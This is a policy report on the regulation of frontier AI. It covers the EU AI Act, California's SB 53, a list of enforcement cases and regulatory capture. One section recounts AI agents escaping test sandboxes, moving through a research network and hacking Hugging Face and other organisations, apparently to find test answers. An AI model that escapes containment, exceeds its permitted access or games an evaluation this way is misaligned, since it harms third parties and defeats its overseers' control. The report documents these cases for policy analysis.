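# Regulatory intervention in frontier AI: how little it has been used, and why

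## What counts as regulatory intervention in frontier AI, and who can do it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that train them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from translation to programming, and other firms build products on it. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware counted five major frontier developers in the United States: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

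Governments began seriously considering regulation of frontier AI in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That year OpenAI called for licences for the most powerful models, the European Union was revising its draft AI law to cover them, and governments met in Britain for an AI Safety Summit. But by mid-2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US federal government was opposing state laws on frontier AI, and the international summits had shifted their focus to investment and adoption.

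A regulator is a public body with the legal power to enforce rules on an industry. Regulatory intervention is an act by a public body that requires, or formally presses, a particular developer to disclose, change, delay or stop something. Passing a new statute does not count as intervention, because it only gives officials a power they can use later.

### The ladder of intervention

Interventions vary a great deal in force. They fall into five steps, from the mildest to the harshest:

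1. Voluntary testing. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it examine their models before release.
2. Compulsory request for information. On 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent model developers its first legally binding questions, as the legal news service Mondaq reported.
3. Formal investigation. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the site, as Help Net Security noted in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.
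4. Binding order or restriction. On 12 June 2026, CSIS records, the US government issued an export control directive that cut off people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.
5. Lawsuit or fine. California's Attorney General may sue a large developer for up to $1 million for each breach of the state's frontier AI law.

Some of these examples fit the definition only loosely. Voluntary testing barely counts as intervention, because the company can decline. The Grok investigation is based on the Digital Services Act, an EU law about online platforms. The Commission had opened no formal investigation under the AI Act by 4 December 2026, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it was planning two. The California example describes a power rather than a use of it.

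Officials can use strong measures without first trying every milder one. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme for early access to new models, and in the same month it blocked two models outright.

### Bodies that can only ask

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the form used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

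Developers give CAISI their models before public release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the models can do in areas such as hacking or biological weapons. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, all under voluntary agreements with the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis of the centre's position after the June order, notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The centre's existence is not secured by statute either.

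The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models and lacks regulatory powers. Transformer nonetheless judges it the more influential of the two within its own government, because it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and its findings inform regulators' work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released documents alongside new models that list vulnerabilities UK AISI found. A tester without regulatory powers can therefore have influence if others choose to act on its findings.

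### Bodies that can compel

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is the only body described here whose legal powers were written to cover the models themselves.

The American bodies mostly work with older and more general powers. State attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, can sue AI companies, like any other business, under consumer protection law, and California's can also enforce a frontier AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection and competition agency, can demand information from companies and take them to court over unfair or deceptive practices. It could pursue a developer for lying about a product's safety, but it has no specific mandate to decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

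The Commerce Department controls exports, meaning it decides which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. It formally made the June 2026 decision on Mythos and Fable. The department can cut off a large share of a model's users this way, but CAISI, one of its offices, has to ask the developer for access to the model.

### The EU AI Act

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one chapter sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that place them on the EU market.

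Every provider falls under the lighter layer. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
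- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider that releases its model openly, including the weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), does not have to meet the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm. The Commission's list includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier obligations under *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

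Neither article sets a limit on acceptable risk. A company can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. One that doesn't must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission then has to make a technical judgement, and the Act's enforcement powers exist largely to get it the facts it needs.

Under *Article 91*, the Commission may demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the provider's information was sufficient.

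Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it and at every level that the company's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

Restrictions come next. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, limit a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the rules.

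*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, whether intentionally or through negligence, and also for ignoring a request for information, answering one misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to carry out a measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

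The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office could hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies but could not compel them to act. It intends to continue these dialogues. The European Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they have not been enough. Articles 91, 92 and 93 also each provide for a structured dialogue before a formal request. A low count of formal acts in Europe may therefore partly reflect a policy of talking first.

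### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It is much narrower than the EU's law and deals only with catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control.

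A company's duties under the law depend on the computing used to train its models and on its revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the law concerns these companies.

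A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It describes, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. State officials do not approve the contents, but a company that departs from its framework breaks the law, so a promise that used to be voluntary becomes enforceable.

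Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, in which large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from using their models inside the company.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Bloomberg reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both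 disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. On the wording of SB 53, an episode like that would probably not be reportable unless it injured someone, did catastrophic damage or involved deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each breach, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect the money. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The Act gives officials no power to inspect a model or order its withdrawal. Officials receive documents and can go to court if a company withholds them, makes false statements or ignores its own framework.

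*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends this design. It argues that a sensible law should begin by producing evidence, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. In its view, companies should design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government should check the claims they make. SB 53 currently provides for little of this checking. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they are not required to use any.

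New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws with similar aims, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. Illinois went further by requiring outside evaluation, according to CSIS.

No US federal statute does the same. The June 2026 executive order on early access to models is voluntary, and so is the safety pact that President Trump announced that September, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A federal law could also override, or preempt, the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it is preempted.

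### The claim in dispute

One common explanation for the rarity of intervention is political. Regulatory capture is the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry or another special interest. In political interference, elected leaders or their staff override or silence an expert agency, whether or not any company asked them to. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, and Transformer attributes the move partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. That looks like interference, and it can hardly be capture by Anthropic. Other cases are less clear. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office.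 Such an arrangement makes interference easier, but it does not show that any has taken place.

The other explanation is about knowledge. Information asymmetry means that a developer knows much more about its models than the regulator does. Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, access, legal powers and skills that let a regulator reach and defend its own judgement. A body can have some of these and lack the rest. CAISI has early access to models and, in Transformer's estimate, some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but it cannot order a company to do anything. California's Attorney General can sue a developer over a false statement about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not give that office access to the model to check the statement.

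Together, the two explanations form the claim to be tested, that governments seldom intervene in frontier AI because of political influence and technical complexity. Any count of interventions must account for when legal powers took effect, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the AI Office could not compel anyone until August 2026. The cause is harder to establish. That requires cases in which officials had the legal power and a reason to act but held back because someone influential pressed them to or because they could not judge the model.

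## How often have regulators intervened so far?

Until the summer of 2026, European and American authorities rarely did more than question frontier developers, with Italy the main exception. Then in June the US government blocked two Anthropic models, in August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, and in November California sued OpenAI. Much of the later activity followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face. Even so, by 6 December no authority in Europe or the United States had publicly used a law written for AI to restrict or fine a frontier developer.

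### Early cases: Italy and the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that predates ChatGPT by several years. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, that ChatGPT produced false information about people, and that nothing kept young children off the service. OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy.

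The Garante then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI published a fuller account of how it used personal data, added a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. Few other regulators have changed a frontier company's product so quickly. The Garante did not need special knowledge of how the model worked, because its questions were about legal basis, notice and age.

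In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The Garante had also used its emergency power again in January 2025, against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot had become popular worldwide within days.

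In July 2023 the Washington Post published a demand of about 20 pages that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent to OpenAI. The FTC asked how the company dealt with false and damaging statements that ChatGPT made about real people, and about a software bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. It announced no result in the next two years. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The FTC issued these orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

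In these early cases, the authorities were protecting people's data, reputations and children, all of which existing law already covered. None of the cases concerned catastrophic risk.

### China checks services before release

In China, by contrast, the regulator is involved before the public sees a product. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Companies assess their own models against a national standard and submit the results for review by provincial and then national officials.

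The standard, which a Chinese technical committee issued in February 2024, requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Most of the risks the questions cover concern content, above all political speech but also discrimination and breaches of privacy.

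By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration in China, and a year later the total had more than doubled. Many of them are narrow products from companies that are not frontier developers. Still, a Chinese developer cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public without regulatory review, while neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires approval for a release. The Chinese figures show that a state can review hundreds of models if it requires review before release and settles for testing what the models say, but they are not evidence that Chinese officials are better at judging dangerous capabilities.

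### The first complaint under SB 53

About six weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project argued that, at that rating, the framework required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

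OpenAI replied that it was in compliance. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with high cyber capability could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it had seen no evidence that this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it would not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over the complaint is publicly known. The dispute shows why a company's own promises can be hard to enforce. To bring a case, the state would have to show what an ambiguous company document meant and, quite possibly, how autonomous the model was, without any right to test the model.

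### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox* sets out the sequence, largely from OpenAI's own account:

1. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking. It switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released.
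2. The company ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the open internet. The one link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories.
3. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and exploited it. They then obtained wider access rights and worked their way through OpenAI's research network, one computer after another, to a machine that was connected to the internet.
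4. The models' reasoning, according to OpenAI, was that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.
5. They got into Hugging Face's servers with the help of stolen credentials and reached its production database.
6. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and made the connection public on 21 July.

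Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It first said the attack lasted some hours, but California's lawyers later said it lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

Other disclosures came within weeks. The day before its announcement, OpenAI had reported that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during security tests. In this case, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), Irregular, a firm that ran tests for Anthropic, had misconfigured the environment, so the models had real internet access in what was supposed to be a simulation.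 The attacks were fairly simple and relied on weak passwords and poorly protected services. On 6 August Meta said that one of its models had gone online by itself and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press story on SHOOTonline.

These reports reached the public because the companies chose to publish them. KQED notes that SB 53's narrow reporting duty expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, so the hack apparently fell outside that law. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* refers to earlier reporting that OpenAI had notified the EU of the same hack under the AI Act.

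### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers within weeks of receiving them in August 2026, almost certainly on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in an interview of 26 August that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. The later date probably comes from her LinkedIn post about the requests for information, which she published on the weekend of 29–30 August, according to an AFP report in Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

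One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. The other was about copyright, and Mondaq reports that it went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission said the two sets had more than 30 recipients in total but did not name them.

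Each document was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The AI Act is stricter, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that ignore a request. The Commission nonetheless played down the step. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the letters simple requests and said dialogue with all the companies was continuing. Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

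In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to the summer's hacks. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had first looked at documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered and found them insufficient. A wire report, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, also named the two companies and quoted Virkkunen's view that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

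KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent two requests to each company and received the replies on 24 November. Officials asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or possibly in January. Those people suggested a legal theory that the hacks could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models still being tested. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, which was still its position on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

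The AI Office sent its first questions after about three weeks and was reportedly preparing investigations within four months, which is fast for a new regulator. The Commission had already been investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act since January.

### American states

State attorneys general were already active before the Hugging Face incident, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten-count complaint seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and court orders (PPC Land, 2026). The suit relies on the state's consumer protection statute and on common law, the rules courts have developed on matters such as negligence. Later that month, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of subjects, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State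 Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

At least eight states were suing OpenAI by mid-November, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to harm themselves or others. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

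After the July hack, the states turned to the company's conduct inside its own laboratory. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, and arguing that it might have broken consumer protection law, as Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported. The letter, sent on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), was not binding. Its account of the hack cites stories by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, which suggests that the states were relying on press reports.

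Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a press release of 24 August from the Alabama Attorney General, announced that the subpoena demanded OpenAI answer for what Steve Marshall called its lack of oversight and safeguards. California followed with its own investigation and subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates both to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates the subpoena to October. California may have issued more than one, since its lawyers refer to subpoenas in the plural.

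### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It is the first known lawsuit by a US state over how a frontier developer tests its models, rather than over how its product affects customers.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the Civil Code's provisions on public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's heading cites these two laws but not SB 53.

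Bonta argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public. The company had said that it tested dangerous models in secure sandboxes and watched them closely. According to the state, it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state also argues that letting agents enter third parties' systems without permission is an unlawful or unfair practice. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any social value it has.

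Both claims require the hack to have been foreseeable, and much of the complaint argues that it was. Bonta alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and he rejects the idea that the hack was a freak event caused by rogue machines. The complaint also alleges that agents entered foreign government databases that held sensitive health information and, in one attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI told Bonta's office that agents had slipped out of its control in tests on more than 80 occasions. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents, but as IBTimes UK points out, these are losses of control that the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

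OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give his answer some support. But the deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate, and the disclosures don't settle that.

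The state is asking for several things:

- court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition;
- the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct;
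- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The penalties could be trivial. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misleading communication separately, as California courts have done in other consumer cases. The choice of law was not obvious, because SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single breach. But SB 53's reporting duty seems not to have covered the July test, while the older statute applies to any business that deceives the public.

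The case bears on the two explanations for rare intervention. Bonta sued even though OpenAI is an important source of money for California. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta also sued without knowing the full facts. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This lack of information may have encouraged the lawsuit, since a court can compel a company to produce evidence it has withheld.

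So far these are allegations. By the reports of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### How many cases went all the way

At least three cases in Europe and the United States led to a binding order or restriction: Italy's orders against OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, and the US block on Anthropic's models in June 2026. One also led to a fine, which a court has since annulled. None of the lawsuits in the table below is known to have produced a judgment against a developer.

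The three restrictions were imposed under privacy law and export control law, and the lawsuits are based on consumer protection, negligence and nuisance law. Only the AI Office's requests were made under laws written for AI. Those laws had therefore been used little by December 2026, but they were new. When Bonta sued, SB 53 had been in force for less than eleven months, and the AI Office had been able to compel answers for three and a half months. Investigations and lawsuits usually take longer than that to finish.

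Under general law, by contrast, intervention is no longer rare. By late November, OpenAI alone faced at least nine lawsuits from American states, including California's. But the interventions are concentrated on that company, and nearly all concern harm its chatbot does to users.

### What the count leaves out

A count of orders and fines leaves out informal pressure, which can work. In September 2025 Bonta met Altman about the safety of children who use ChatGPT and said he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). KQED mentions that OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company that autumn was tied to an agreement with Bonta. An attorney general who can hold up a corporate restructuring has a good deal of influence over the company.

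Counts of formal interventions miss more in Europe, because the AI Office prefers compliance dialogues to formal demands. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. The copyright requests of August 2026 went to companies that had skipped the compliance dialogues, which suggests taking part can help a company avoid a formal demand.

Companies also change course before anyone orders them to. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It is hard to know how much regulators influenced these decisions, because OpenAI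 was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had just suffered an embarrassing security failure. The same uncertainty applies to the voluntary commitments that companies accepted under the White House Accord of September 2026.

Some formal acts are secret. California will not confirm its investigations, and the Commission does not name the recipients of its requests.

The list can also exaggerate how much regulators have intervened. The Hugging Face hack alone accounts for the Alabama and California entries and part of the European ones. A request for documents gets one line, the same as an order that removes a model from the market.

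The largest gap in the record is how many incidents regulators could have acted on. Nobody outside the companies knows how often models escape control during testing, and the United States has no general requirement that companies disclose it. OpenAI reported more than 80 cases only after an attorney general began asking. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers had reported none when KQED checked in July, but Meta's later admission suggests that a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened.

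The table below lists the main cases by date. It omits CAISI's voluntary tests and China's registrations, which apply to every public service of the relevant kind.

| Date | Authority and company | Legal basis | Step reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy's Garante, OpenAI | GDPR | Binding order | ChatGPT returned after four weeks, with changes |
| July 2023 | US FTC, OpenAI | Consumer protection law | Compulsory request | No result announced in the next two years |
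| December 2024 | Italy's Garante, OpenAI | GDPR | Fine of €15 million | Rome court annulled it in March 2026 |
| January 2025 | Italy's Garante, DeepSeek | GDPR | Binding order | Limits on processing Italian users' data |
| September 2025 | US FTC, seven companies | FTC's power to study industries | Compulsory request | Study of companion chatbots |
| January 2026 | European Commission, X (Grok) | Digital Services Act | Formal investigation | Investigation opened |
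| February 2026 | Private complaint to California about OpenAI | SB 53 | None known | Attorney General would not confirm or deny an inquiry |
| June 2026 | Florida, OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer protection and common law | Lawsuit | No judgment known |
| June 2026 | Coalition of US states, OpenAI | Not stated publicly | Request for information | OpenAI said it was cooperating |
| June 2026 | US government, Anthropic | Export control law | Binding restriction | Foreign users lost access to two models |
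| August 2026 | AI Office, more than 30 companies | EU AI Act | Compulsory request | Recipients not named |
| August 2026 | Alabama, OpenAI | State investigative powers | Subpoena and investigation | No result known |
| September or October 2026 | California, OpenAI | State investigative powers | Subpoena and investigation | Led to the November lawsuit |
| By October 2026 | AI Office, OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Act | Compulsory request | Replies under assessment; formal investigations reportedly planned |
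| November 2026 | California, OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Lawsuit | No ruling yet |

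## What is regulatory capture, and what does research find in AI policy?

Regulators have rarely intervened in frontier AI. Capture by AI companies could explain this, but so could new laws, cautious officials, or agencies that cannot evaluate AI models. Telling these causes apart requires an account of how capture works and a standard for proving it.

### How an industry comes to steer its regulator

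The economist George Stigler published the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes its thesis that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, governments supply regulation and industries compete to obtain it. A government can pay subsidies, keep new competitors out, hold back substitute products or help companies fix prices, and an industry can offer votes and campaign money in return. The public has less influence because each person has little at stake. A rule might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a few companies and cost each citizen a few cents, so the companies hire lobbyists and most citizens never hear of it.

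Third Bit's blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling, as a textbook case. The agency rubber-stamped inspection reports until the Obama administration abolished it and divided its work among three new agencies. Capture can involve corruption, but under Stigler's theory it does not have to.

In Stigler's account, companies wanted regulation because it protected them from rivals. In their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss gave more weight to the opposite case, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Here, companies weaken a rule or its enforcement until they have to do less than the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the industry has skewed the rules in its favor but the public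 is still better off with them, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new regulator.

In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which companies gain influence over regulators by sending them large amounts of information. US agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored something important. An agency therefore cannot discard a long technical submission unread, and companies that can afford it have an incentive to send more. Groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, so most of the material officials receive comes from the industry.

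James Kwak, who studied how banks were regulated before the 2008 financial crisis, proposed a subtler route called cultural capture. Officials tend to adopt the views of people they admire, know socially or see as members of their own group. A regulator influenced in this way sincerely believes that the industry is right.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled regulation in complex fields, where firms hold most of the expertise that officials need. The more complex the field, the more an agency depends on what firms tell it, and the closer its rules come to what firms prefer. Legislators who foresee this have a reason not to regulate at all. If McCarty is right, the political and technical explanations for rare intervention in AI overlap, because officials' lack of knowledge gives the industry its influence.

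### The difference between influence and capture

Persuading an official with true information is not regulatory capture. If a developer shows the EU's AI Office that a safety test gives false alarms, and the Office drops the test, the developer gets what it wanted without any loss to the public.

Carpenter accordingly sets a demanding standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture has to show:

1. what policy would have served the public interest;
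2. that the actual policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry meant to bring this about and did enough to explain a good part of the shift.

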